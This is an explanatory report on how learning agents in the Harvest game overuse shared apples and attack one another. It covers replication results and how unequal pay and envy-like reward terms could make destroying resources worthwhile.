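# How Unequal Reward Affects Whether Learning Agents Damage Shared Resources

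## Shared resources, learning agents and kinds of inequality

Harvest is a video game that researchers built for computer programs, called agents, to play. A dozen agents move around a walled grid collecting apples, and each apple gives one point to the agent that steps on it. Apples grow back only near other apples. When a patch is down to its last apple, it slowly refills if the agents leave that apple alone, but if one of them eats it, the patch stays bare until the game restarts. A lone agent would have no reason to eat the last apple except near the end of the game, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a large suite of such games. An agent with another nearby does have a reason, because the other may eat the apple first.

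The agents start out knowing none of this. They learn by trial and error which actions earn points, and groups of them often learn to strip the patches they depend on. In the basic game, every agent earns the same for an apple. But some agents could earn half as much per apple as others, start far from the apples, or simply finish each round with less. To answer whether unequal reward makes learning agents damage what they share, we first need to describe the game and then what "unequal" and "damage" can mean in it, because researchers have used both words to mean several different things.

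### Stock and flow

Economists call a resource like the apple patch a common-pool resource because it is hard to fence off and each unit that one user takes leaves less for the others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) lists fisheries, groundwater, grazing land, irrigation systems and geosynchronous orbit as examples. A renewable common-pool resource has a stock, the amount that exists now, and a flow, the amount that regrows per unit of time. Users can keep harvesting indefinitely if they take only the flow. Because the flow depends on the stock, taking more than the flow shrinks the stock and reduces later flows.

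An agent that takes from a shared resource keeps the whole gain but bears only a share of the loss. Suppose twelve agents share an orchard equally, and eating one apple now means six fewer apples later. The eater gains one apple and loses half of one, so eating benefits it even though the group loses five apples overall. The other eleven have the same incentive. An agent that holds back can't prevent this loss alone, because the others eat what it leaves.

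### The rules of Harvest

Perolat and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind adapted the game from laboratory experiments in which people steered figures around a screen. *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite with its own version of the game, traces the idea to experiments that Marco Janssen and colleagues published in 2010. The DeepMind team called their version "the commons game". The name Harvest appears in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018).

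An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets. On each step an agent moves one square in one of four directions, turns left or right, stands still, or fires a beam. The beam removes any agent in its path from play for 25 steps, which is called tagging, or zapping in some papers. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target can't pick apples while it is out of play, and the shooter loses picking time while it aims.

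In the game, each empty apple square has a chance of regrowing its apple on each step, and that chance depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

(The average wait is one divided by the chance, and it assumes that the neighbourhood stays as it is in the meantime.)

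In a patch of five apples arranged in a plus sign, far from any others, each square lies within two squares of the other four. If an agent eats two apples, each empty square regrows with a chance of 0.05 per step, so the patch yields a new apple every ten steps on average. If it eats a third, each of the three empty squares has a chance of only 0.01, and a new apple appears about every 33 steps. If it eats all five, nothing regrows for the rest of the episode. A full patch yields nothing either, because it has no empty squares. The yield is highest with three apples left, and eating one more cuts it to about a third. Ignoring walking time, an agent that always leaves three apples collects about 100 in an episode, while an agent that strips the patch at once collects five.

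These numbers apply only to the 2017 game. Hughes and colleagues set the chances of regrowth at 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 for one, two, and three or more apples nearby, and their beam takes 50 points from the target and one from the shooter instead of removing anybody. In *Melting Pot 2.0* the chances are 0.001, 0.005 and 0.025, so an apple with one other nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow, as long as a whole episode of the original game. *Gossip Agents* (2026) still uses the beam that removes its target, and in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) language models play a version with apples that ripen and rot. A rate of picking that sustains the apples in one version can wipe them out in another, so comparisons are safest between groups that the same researchers trained under the same rules.

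### What a learning agent does

Harvest is an example of a partially observed Markov game. When the world is in state s, each agent i sees only part of it, the observation oᵢ = O(s, i), and all agents act at the same time, with agent i taking action aᵢ. Agent i then receives the reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), where N is the number of agents, and the next state s′ comes from a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N). "Markov" means that, given the current state and actions, earlier history does not affect the probabilities of the next state.

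A policy is a rule for acting. Written πᵢ(a | o), it gives the probability that agent i takes action a when it sees o. The agent's return Gᵢ is the sum of its rewards over an episode. In training, the agents usually maximise a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less:

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ,₀ + γ rᵢ,₁ + γ² rᵢ,₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, which Perolat and colleagues set at 0.99. At that rate, a point received 100 steps from now is worth 0.37 of a point today. The same discount applies to the reward from any apple that takes 100 steps to regrow.

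Most of the experiments use independent learning: each agent updates its own policy from its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, spell out how. Each agent has a neural network that estimates Q(o, a), the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a on seeing o. After an experience in which it earned r and then saw o′, training moves the estimate a small way, with step size η, towards what happened:

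Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available next. The agent chooses all of its actions at random at first, and this share falls to a tenth during training. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the agent does not reason about why.

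The formula has no term for other agents' rewards, so an ordinary independent learner can't respond directly to a neighbour's higher reward. It can respond only to the effects of the neighbour's actions, such as missing apples or being hit by a beam. To make the learner respond to the gap itself, a programmer has to add a term to its reward function that compares its reward with others'. Hughes and colleagues did this with inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for receiving less or more than others.

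### When restraint is a dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when all do so. Leibo and colleagues define it for two agents using four payoffs. Each agent earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The situation is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R (greed motivates defection) or P > S (fear motivates it). In a game like Harvest, no single action counts as defection, so the payoffs belong to whole policies, and researchers estimate them by pairing cooperative and defecting policies in every combination and having them play.

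*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports such estimates for Harvest with two agents, in reward per step. Two restrained agents earn about 0.3 each, and two defectors earn about 0.06 each. A lone defector earns about 0.9 and its victim about −0.01, because that version has a small time penalty. Greed and fear are both present, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the condition 2R > T + S fails, because two restrained agents collect about 0.6 in total, while a defector and its victim collect about 0.89. The pair would therefore earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both holding back.

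Hughes and colleagues use a definition for any number of agents that leaves out this condition. A game qualifies if everyone prefers general cooperation to general defection and to being the one exploited, and if greed or fear is present. They show that their version of Harvest qualifies by drawing a Schelling diagram, which plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn as the number of other cooperators rises.

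The label "defecting" can cover both overharvesting and attacking another agent. In the two-agent estimates above, a defector both stuns the other agent and strips the apples. Hughes and colleagues made agents cooperate by blocking them from picking where apples are sparse, but this restriction did not cover the beam.

### Overuse, disabling rivals and costly damage

An agent overuses a resource when it takes from it faster than the resource regrows because it wants what it takes. For example, an agent that eats all five apples in the plus-shaped patch overuses the patch. It eats the apples because each one earns a point, and it ruins the patch as a by-product.

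Disabling a rival harms that agent but may leave the resource untouched. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering in which two agents compete for apples that always come back after a fixed time, however many the agents eat, so the supply can't run out. An agent can put the other out of play for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. Neither gets any points for the hit, so the attacker gains only the apples that its absent rival can't collect.

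Costly damage is an act that lowers the resource or another agent's return and brings the actor no direct reward. Hughes and colleagues isolate it in a small game, Take apples. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the agent on the right has a button that deletes every apple its neighbour hasn't yet eaten, without gaining any itself. Tagging also fits the definition, since it brings no reward at the moment of the hit, but it can help the agent get more apples later, which the button can't do because the rooms don't connect. An agent that tags its rivals may therefore just be trying to reach more apples, so tagging alone is weak evidence that it would destroy anything when it had nothing to gain.

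Even outright destruction can be ambiguous in this way. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a family of games called Territory, where agents claim ground by colouring it and can also permanently destroy parts of it, making them useless to everyone. In one version the agents start in separate rooms, and breaking a wall opens the way into a neighbour's room. A count of broken walls would therefore include both walls broken out of spite and walls broken to take a neighbour's territory.

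### Four kinds of inequality

Outcomes are unequal when agents end an episode with different returns, whatever the cause. Perolat and colleagues produced unequal outcomes among agents with the same reward function and the same beam by putting walls around parts of the map. The first agent that learned to keep others out of a room took most of the reward for a long time. This inequality resulted from what the agents learned, so it can't have started that learning, though it may affect what happens afterwards.

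Rewards are unequal when agents receive different amounts for the same act. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five received a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five received 1.5.

Agents can also differ in abilities or access. In one experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only one agent in twelve could use the beam. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), two of the four agents start close to the apples and the other two start farther away, but all four earn one point per apple.

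The remaining kind of inequality is in starting wealth. In Take apples, the agent on the left begins with twice as many apples in its room as the agent on the right, which has the button.

A result about one of these does not carry over to another, as the definition of V shows. If apples are an agent's only source of reward, halving its reward per apple halves the value of every policy open to it, so its best policy against given opponents stays the same. Any effect of the lower reward must therefore come through the learning process, the other agents' behaviour or a comparison term. By contrast, removing an agent's beam or moving its starting place changes what it can achieve, and so may well change its best policy.

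Demir and colleagues tested unequal rewards and unequal beam widths separately in the same game. Among ordinary independent learners, the disadvantaged agents tagged more aggressively when rewards were unequal. When beam widths were unequal, the advantaged agents, those with the wider beam, tagged more effectively.

### Measuring a group

A single agent's score is a poor measure of how a group is doing, because one agent can score well while the apples run out. Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures for groups, which later work on Harvest has largely kept.

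Efficiency is the reward that all agents together collect, divided by the number of steps. (The sentence that introduces it in their paper speaks of an average over players, but the formula gives group reward per step.)

Sustainability is the average step at which each agent receives rewards, averaged over all agents. It is about 500 if the agents pick apples evenly through a 1,000-step episode, and closer to 50 if they strip the map in the first 100 steps. It doesn't measure the stock of apples directly, so if an agent destroyed apples without eating them, the damage would affect the metric only by reducing later harvests.

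Peace is the average number of agents in play. If none of the twelve agents ever tags another, the score is 12, and each hit lowers it by 25/1,000, or 0.025. The measure doesn't show who fired, so Demir and colleagues also count the tags that each agent makes.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality. With Gᵢ for the return of agent i:

Equality = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Gᵢ )

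The double sum counts every pair of agents twice. If four agents each have a return of 10, all the differences are zero and equality is 1. If the same 40 points are split 30, 10, 0 and 0, the six pairs differ by 20, 30, 30, 10, 10 and 0. These differences add up to 100, or 200 when each pair is counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so equality is 1 − 200/320 = 0.375. If one agent took everything, equality would be 0.25, the lowest possible value for four agents whose returns are never negative.

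Equality does not depend on the size of the harvest, so four agents that ruin the orchard and get one apple each still score 1, the maximum. When agents earn different amounts per apple, the measure also mixes differences in pay with differences in behavior. If five agents earn 0.5 per apple, five earn 1.5, and each eats ten apples, they have all behaved identically, yet their returns are 5 and 15 and equality is 0.75. Efficiency has a related flaw, because an apple eaten by a agent earning 1.5 counts three times as much as one eaten by an agent earning 0.5. Group reward can then rise while the number of apples eaten falls, so a study of unequal pay needs to count apples as well as reward.

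## How equally paid agents exhaust a resource and fight over it

Agents strip the map of apples even when they all earn one point per apple. So if a researcher gives half the agents a smaller reward and then finds bare patches, only a comparison with an equally rewarded group can show whether the unequal rewards had an effect. Two DeepMind papers from 2017 supplied the first results for equally rewarded agents. Other researchers have since rebuilt one of the two games and confirmed some of those results but not others. The experiments also show that equally rewarded agents can end up with unequal earnings by driving one another away from the apples, which sometimes reduces the damage.

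### Why stripping a patch pays

Perolat and colleagues give the standard prediction of economics for agents that bear only a share of the loss they cause: each keeps taking as long as its share is smaller than its gain. Take the plus-shaped patch of five apples again. With three apples left, it yields a new apple every ten steps on average. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that eats each new apple as it appears can expect

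0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

so the stream is worth ten apples today. Eating the last three apples brings in three and ends the stream. A lone agent would give up ten apples to get three, so it should leave them.

If m agents split the stream equally, each agent's share is worth 10/m apples. An agent that strips the patch still gets three apples but loses only its own share of the stream. With three agents, that share is worth 3.3 apples, so an agent still does better by not stripping the patch. With four, it is worth 2.5 apples, so an agent does better by stripping the patch, even though the group loses ten apples and gains three.

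An agent can also have this incentive while it has the patch to itself, if a rival might come and strip it. Suppose a rival does so with probability q on each step. The stream is then worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − q)) apples, since each future apple counts only if no rival has come first. That value drops below three apples once q passes about 0.024, or one visit every 42 steps. Twelve agents roaming one map could easily visit a patch that often.

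Impatience can have the same effect even without rivals. With a discount factor below about 0.967, the stream is worth less than three apples, and even a lone agent would strip the patch. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of overuse by groups of language-model agents, credits Sorger (1998) with the result that sufficiently impatient users deplete a resource. It traces the biology to Schaefer (1954), whose model gives the largest sustainable harvest when the stock is at half its maximum, much as the patch yields most with three apples out of five. Garrett Hardin made the argument that people overuse shared resources famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, and in 1993 Turner argued that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce it.

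Both sides of each comparison are in apples, so a lower reward per apple changes none of these results.

Perolat and colleagues add that taking is typically the better choice whatever the others do. The arithmetic above doesn't go that far, because an agent with few and reliable neighbours gains by holding back. Newer measurements don't go that far either. In *SocialJax*, researchers mixed restrained agents with selfish ones in different proportions and recorded what each kind earned. An agent did better by cooperating when all the others cooperated, and better by defecting when some of them defected. A single defector was enough to hurt everybody on an open map. It typically ate the last apple in a patch, while the restrained agents, which had learned to leave more apples standing, tended to pick even less when a defector was around. Fear therefore drives overuse in that version more than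 greed does. (The two-agent estimates in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* did show greed, but there a defector also stunned its victim.)

If agents overuse the apples because others bear most of the loss, they should overuse them less when they bear more of it themselves. *SocialJax* tests this with seven agents that get the same reward per apple. Each keeps a fixed share of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the others. The weight in the table is how much a point earned by another agent adds to an agent's reward, relative to a point it earns itself. At 0 the agents are purely selfish, and at 1 they all receive the same reward.

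| Weight on another agent's reward | Return, open map | Return, apples in two closed rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 |

On the open map, selfish agents collect about a sixth of what agents with a common reward collect. They leave an average of 0.9 apples on the map, compared with about 24 for agents with a common reward. So dividing the loss among the agents does explain most of the damage. But moderate sharing hardly changes the return on the open map, even though each agent gives away 60% of its earnings at a weight of 0.25. When the apples are in rooms, the same amount of sharing more than doubles the return. These agents learn with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating Q, so the result doesn't depend on the algorithm that DeepMind used in 2017.

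### One agent, then twelve

A group might also ruin its apples because its members can't learn restraint. An agent that leaves an apple gives up a point now and gains from it only much later, and a simple learner could miss the connection. Perolat and colleagues checked this with a single agent on a small map, where even an agent that moves at random sometimes eats every apple. The agent's return rose steadily with training, and it learned a route close to the best possible one, harvesting apples without destroying the stock.

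This shows that the algorithm can learn to harvest sustainably. It is an imperfect control, because the group experiments used a different and much larger map. A lone agent couldn't have failed this test on that map, because the researchers designed it so that one agent can't empty it but several easily can.

Twelve agents share the large map, each controlled by its own small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent sees a window that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It sees itself in blue and all other agents in red, so it can't tell its rivals apart. The window also doesn't show how much any agent has earned, so resentment of richer agents can't explain how the agents treat each other.

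Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

The first phase lasted about 900 episodes. The agents initially moved at random and ate any apples they walked into. They were too inefficient to do much harm, and the group's total reward was close to its peak. They then learned to head for the densest patches. They also learned to stop using the beam, because firing it brought them no benefit that they could detect. The peace measure therefore rose, but sustainability was already falling slowly.

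The stock then collapsed because every agent picked apples as fast as it could, and the patches had no time to recover. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when the agents moved at random, even though each agent had become better at finding and picking them. In a video of the agents after 1,100 episodes, the last apple is gone about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents walk around an empty map for the rest of it.

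The recovery started at around episode 1,500. With few apples left, agents learned that hitting a rival kept it from taking apples they could then take themselves. At first they did this only when apples were very scarce, but they kept firing at each other as apples grew more plentiful, and the peace measure fell steadily. Meanwhile, total reward and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. A video after 3,900 episodes shows apples on the map throughout the episode.

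The researchers attribute this to there being fewer agents in play. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so 240 hits per episode would keep the equivalent of six agents out the whole time. With fewer agents picking, patches are less likely to lose all their apples. On this account, the agents in play still pick for themselves and have not learned to hold back for the sake of the group.

To test the explanation, Perolat and colleagues trained the agents again with the beam disabled. Unable to attack each other, the agents ended with considerably lower sustainability than in the run with the beam, and they frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

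### Why agents fire on one another

Leibo and colleagues had studied what an agent gains from a hit, which earns no reward, in the two-agent game Gathering. Apples in Gathering always come back, so the agents' fighting can't be a response to the supply running out for good. The researchers varied how long an apple takes to come back after an agent eats it and how long an agent stays out of play after two hits. They trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under each combination and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play.

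Agents fired more when apples were slower to return and when removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where further training changed the firing rate, the rate nearly always rose.

A rough calculation helps explain both effects. Suppose an agent can pick at most ten apples in 100 steps. If 20 or more grow in that time, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, and neither gains by removing the other. If only ten grow, each agent gets five while both are present, and an agent left alone gets all ten. Suppose also that aiming and firing takes ten steps, in which the attacker would otherwise have picked half an apple. Removing the rival for 100 steps then gains the attacker five extra apples, but removing it for five steps gains only a quarter of an apple, which is less than the attacker lost by aiming and firing.

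To find out what kind of dilemma the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from the settings with scarce apples and long removals, and had them play each other in every pairing. Where the payoffs met the conditions for a social dilemma, they mostly formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one can have all the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, but each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful victim never does. So an agent gets more apples by being aggressive, whichever type it faces.

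The agents' design also affected how aggressive they were. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, which the researchers attributed to extra experience improving dodging more than aiming. Agents that discounted the future less were more aggressive, since a hit benefits the agent only later, when it picks apples in the rival's absence. Patience leads a lone agent on the patch in Harvest to preserve the stock, but it makes an agent in Gathering more willing to attack, so far-sighted agents do not generally treat their neighbours better.

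Results from Harvest partly agree with these findings. Agents there also first used the beam when apples were scarce, but they later used it when apples were plentiful too, which agents in Gathering had little reason to do. This is probably because a rival in Harvest is a threat even in a full patch, since the apples it eats reduce later growth, whereas eaten apples in Gathering grow back on schedule.

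Both papers are nine years old, and their agents were small even by the standards of the time. *SocialJax* and *Gossip Agents* later rebuilt Harvest but not Gathering, so the closest thing to a check on the Gathering results comes from the same company and the same year as the original results.

### Does tagging save the apples?

*SocialJax* reproduced the collapse in Harvest with a different algorithm, as the table above shows, and *Gossip Agents* reproduced it with ten Q-learning agents with a beam in a rebuilt version of the game. Across ten independent runs in *Gossip Agents*, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to roughly 50, while average sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260.

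The recovery has not been replicated as well. *Gossip Agents* describes the three phases from 2017 as background, but the ordinary agents in its own experiment go through only two of them. These agents have the beam and train for more than 5,000 episodes, well past the point at which the DeepMind agents had recovered, but their return stays low and their sustainability declines throughout.

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt Harvest for a project at AI Safety Camp and trained ten agents with the beam and ten without it. As in the DeepMind experiment, the group with the beam collected more reward in total. But its sustainability was lower, whereas Perolat and colleagues had found it to be higher. Reward can rise while sustainability falls because sustainability measures only when agents pick apples, not how many they pick. Dougherty and colleagues ended each episode as soon as the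 apples were gone. They list only one trial for each set-up, so chance could also account for the difference.

It is hard to tell from the original paper, by Perolat and colleagues, why the results differ. One reviewer asked how many runs were averaged to produce the training curves, and the published caption still doesn't give the number. Two reviewers also asked for the code. Some of the settings are inconsistent. The beam is ten squares long in one place and 20 in another, and the episode lasts 1,000 steps in most of the text but 1,100 in the description of the collapse. A detail like beam length could decide the outcome, since a beam that reaches fewer agents reduces the population less.

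Equally paid, self-interested agents will therefore probably strip the map in Harvest, but it is much less certain that fighting will later restore it. So a study of unequal pay could find more tagging alongside either more apples or fewer.

### Holding a territory

So far, any agent could remove any other. Fighting has a different effect when an agent can use it to keep others out of one place. On the patch of five apples, an agent that can reliably exclude its rivals no longer shares the stream or risks losing it. The stream is worth the full ten apples to that agent, as if it were alone on the map, so it has good reason to leave the last three apples unpicked. Economists likewise predict that a private owner will look after a stock because the owner alone bears the future loss from depleting it.

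Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents, while all twelve earned one point per apple. Over repeated training runs, the agent with the beam roamed over a smaller part of the map than the others but collected more apples. It had learned to occupy a territory and fire at any agent that entered, and it generally kept the apples there healthy. The other eleven depleted the rest of the map, which was most of it.

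The researchers compare this with lobster fisheries, where fishers have divided the water into territories, and with the laboratory games that inspired Harvest, in which people often divided the on-screen resource in the same way. But the agents' version is less encouraging as a way to manage a resource, because one agent held a healthy stock in one corner while most of the map was bare. The agents also had unequal abilities from the start, since the other eleven had no beam with which to take their own territory.

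In a second experiment, all twelve agents could use the beam, and the researchers varied the walls instead. They made four maps, each with four regions of apples. On the first, walls enclosed each region, leaving a single entrance. The second had the same walls, but the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster. On the third, each region had two more entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls. The first, third and fourth maps had the same number of apples in the same arrangement.

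Outcomes were more unequal on the maps where a region had only one entrance. An agent could guard that entrance and keep all the others out, and the first to learn this took most of the reward. To see whether the lead lasted, Perolat and colleagues tracked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. It had no lasting advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls. On maps with single entrances, it stayed ahead for a long time but eventually lost its lead if the regions were equally rich, and the other agents never caught up if one region was richer.

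This last result is the most useful for thinking about unequal reward. The agents had the same abilities and were rewarded at the same rate, and none of them owned the rich region at the start. A chance difference in early learning, combined with a difference in the land, was enough to leave one agent permanently better off than the rest. A researcher who looked only at the final returns might conclude that this agent was more capable or was rewarded at a higher rate.

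The walled maps are weaker evidence about the health of the apples, because the researchers report equality and individual rewards for them but no measure of the stock. Later work gives some reason to doubt that agents will learn to guard a stock when walls make it possible. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a version with two defensible rooms, and its designers describe exclusion as a way to turn one hard group problem into several easy problems for single agents. They say agents could in principle do equally well, with less inequality, by taking turns, but that they have never seen agents learn this on their own. In *SocialJax*, however, selfish agents didn't even learn to succeed through exclusion. With the apples in two closed rooms, they earned 71, against 67 on the open map, and left fewer than two apples standing on average.

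### Reading the diagram of taggers and non-taggers

If tagging thins the population and so protects the apples, a group might seem to do best when everybody tags. Perolat and colleagues examined this with a Schelling diagram, which reduces a complicated game to a choice between two policies. Here the choice is between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. The researchers mixed the two kinds in every proportion among twelve players and had them play. (The method is still in use: the researchers behind *OpenSocialJax* drew such diagrams in 2026 for groups of five language-model agents, which they turned into cooperators or defectors by changing one item in the prompt.)

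The horizontal axis shows how many players don't tag, and the three curves show the average return of taggers, of non-taggers, and of all players. If the behaviour of the other eleven agents is held fixed, a single agent should tag when the taggers' curve is higher than the non-taggers' curve. After 3,000 episodes of training, the taggers' curve was higher everywhere, so an agent does better by tagging no matter how many others tag. If every agent chooses the option with the higher return, all twelve end up as taggers. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

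The third curve, which shows how this affects the group, peaked with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so the group collects less when everybody tags than when fewer than half do. (One reviewer read the peak as six non-taggers, which doesn't change the argument.) Removing some agents eases the pressure on the apples, but agents that are aiming or out of play aren't picking, and beyond some point that loss outweighs the benefit.

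The slopes show how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, both curves sloped downwards, so each extra non-tagger reduced the returns of taggers and non-taggers alike. After 3,000 episodes, the curves sloped in opposite directions once there were more than five non-taggers, so one more non-tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. The researchers don't state the reason, but a plausible one is that a player without a beam doesn't threaten those who hold territory, while it competes with the other unarmed players for the apples outside.

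The first and third curves together show that the group collects the most under an unequal arrangement. At the group's best mixture, the five taggers earn more than the seven non-taggers, because the taggers' curve is higher at every point. This arrangement is also unstable, since each of the seven would earn more by using the beam. These results cover only the two kinds of policy that the researchers compared. An equal arrangement in which everybody holds back could collect more, but the comparison did not include such a policy.

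### When inequality and a healthy stock go together

The agent with the only beam had both the highest return and the healthiest apples. *Gossip Agents* reports a similar result using reputation. An agent's reputation falls if others see it eat one of the last two apples in view or tag someone in good standing, and rises if it leaves such an apple alone. This reputation counts as part of its reward. The average number of apples per agent rose from roughly 50 to above 110, and the agents tagged each other less than ordinary agents did. So a group can protect its apples without more fighting, if something else discourages agents from stripping them.

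The researchers tried three versions, in which agents kept their opinions to themselves, shared them with agents nearby, or shared them with everybody. When agents shared opinions with everybody, the group had its highest return and sustainability, but equality was lower than among agents without reputations. The researchers suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole group and spent so much time out of play that it had little chance to repair its reputation. When agents shared opinions only with those nearby, the group kept most of the gain in sustainability and remained about as equal as before.

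In Harvest, inequality can rise while the apple stock recovers. Unequal returns could correlate with the size of the stock simply because some agents keep others away from the apples, even if no agent responds to what another earns. To isolate the effect of unequal reward, an experimenter would have to give all agents the same beam and equally good starting positions, and vary only the reward per apple.

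## When an agent's reward depends on what others earn

An ordinary learning agent maximises only its own return, so anything like resentment can arise in only two ways. Either a programmer includes a comparison with others in the agent's reward, or the agent learns to act on such comparisons because doing so raises its own return.

Language models are a partial exception because they learn from human writing before they play any game, whereas the agents in Harvest start with untrained networks. In one example from *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like choices by language models, Qwen-3-30B cooperates until its opponent makes an aggressive move. It then switches to an option that lowers its own score by four points and also lowers its opponent's. The model may have learned this pattern from its training text, but the switch followed an attack, so retaliation explains it just as well as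 envy does.

### A formula for envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues borrowed their comparison term from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that some people dislike both earning less than others and earning more. In a group of N agents, agent i gets the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and the sums run over the other agents j. The term max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) is the gap between the two agents if j earned more and zero otherwise, so the first sum adds up how far agent i trails those who earned more, and the second adds up how far it leads those who earned less. Dividing by N − 1 turns both sums into averages. The weight α sets how much utility the agent loses for each point it is behind on average, and β does the same for each point it is ahead. With both weights at zero, the agent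 is an ordinary selfish learner.

Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simplified models of envy and guilt. The names are convenient, but each penalty is only a number subtracted from the agent's reward.

Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights on their own agents and got the strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which penalize being behind far more than being ahead. If four agents earn rewards of 30, 10, 0 and 0, the richest loses 1.3 points to guilt and ends with a utility of 28.7. The agent with 10 points is 20 behind the richest, an average of 6.7 across the three other agents. It loses 33 points for this and another 0.3 to guilt, and ends at about −24. The two agents with nothing end at about −67 each.

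### When envy pays for damage

Envy can make it worthwhile for an agent to give up some of its own reward if doing so makes a richer agent lose more. Hughes and colleagues don't work out when this happens, so the arithmetic here is original to this report.

Suppose the poorer of two agents can do something that costs it c and costs the richer agent d. The gap between them shrinks by d − c. If the poorer agent is still behind afterwards, its utility changes by

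α(d − c) − c

and the act pays if α(d − c) > c. If both agents lose the same amount, the gap doesn't change and the poorer agent is simply c worse off. However large α is, an agent gains nothing by destroying something that it and its rival would miss equally.

Unequal reward per apple could make destruction worthwhile for the poorer agent. Suppose an act destroys apples that two agents would have shared, so that each loses one apple. If both earn one point per apple, they lose equally and the act is never worthwhile. But if the poorer agent earns 0.5 points per apple and the richer one 1.5, the poorer agent loses c = 0.5 and the richer one loses d = 1.5. The gap between their rewards shrinks by one point, so the act is worthwhile for the poorer agent once α exceeds 0.5.

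The gap in earnings also persists until the resource is completely destroyed. If each agent eats k apples, the poorer one earns 0.5k and trails by k, so its utility is (0.5 − α)k. When α is above 0.5, this is negative for any k above zero, so among outcomes where both eat equally, the poorer agent does best when neither eats anything.

The condition is easier to compare with real experiments when written as a ratio. The act is worthwhile if the richer agent loses more than 1 + 1/α times what the poorer one loses.

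| Weight on earning less (α) | The richer agent must lose more than |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11 times the actor's loss |
| 0.5 | 3 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times |

Hughes and colleagues used a weight of 5, ten times the threshold in the apple example. At that weight, a destructive act raises the actor's utility even if the richer agent loses only slightly more than the actor. The threshold is somewhat higher in a larger group, because the formula also counts the agents that are as poor as the actor. With five agents at each reward rate, an act that deprives every agent of one apple raises the actor's utility once α exceeds 0.9, still far below 5. Demir and colleagues put inequity-averse agents into Harvest with these same rewards, along with agents that have a social value orientation, meaning that they weigh others' rewards together with their own. But agents in Harvest can destroy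 an apple only by eating it.

An envious agent does better by eating an apple than by destroying it, whenever it can do either. Suppose a richer agent is about to eat an apple worth 1.5 to it. Destroying the apple narrows the gap by 1.5, while eating it earns the poorer agent 0.5 and narrows the gap by 2. So envy should first make agents compete for apples, and should lead to pure destruction only where an agent can destroy apples that it can't reach, or many at once.

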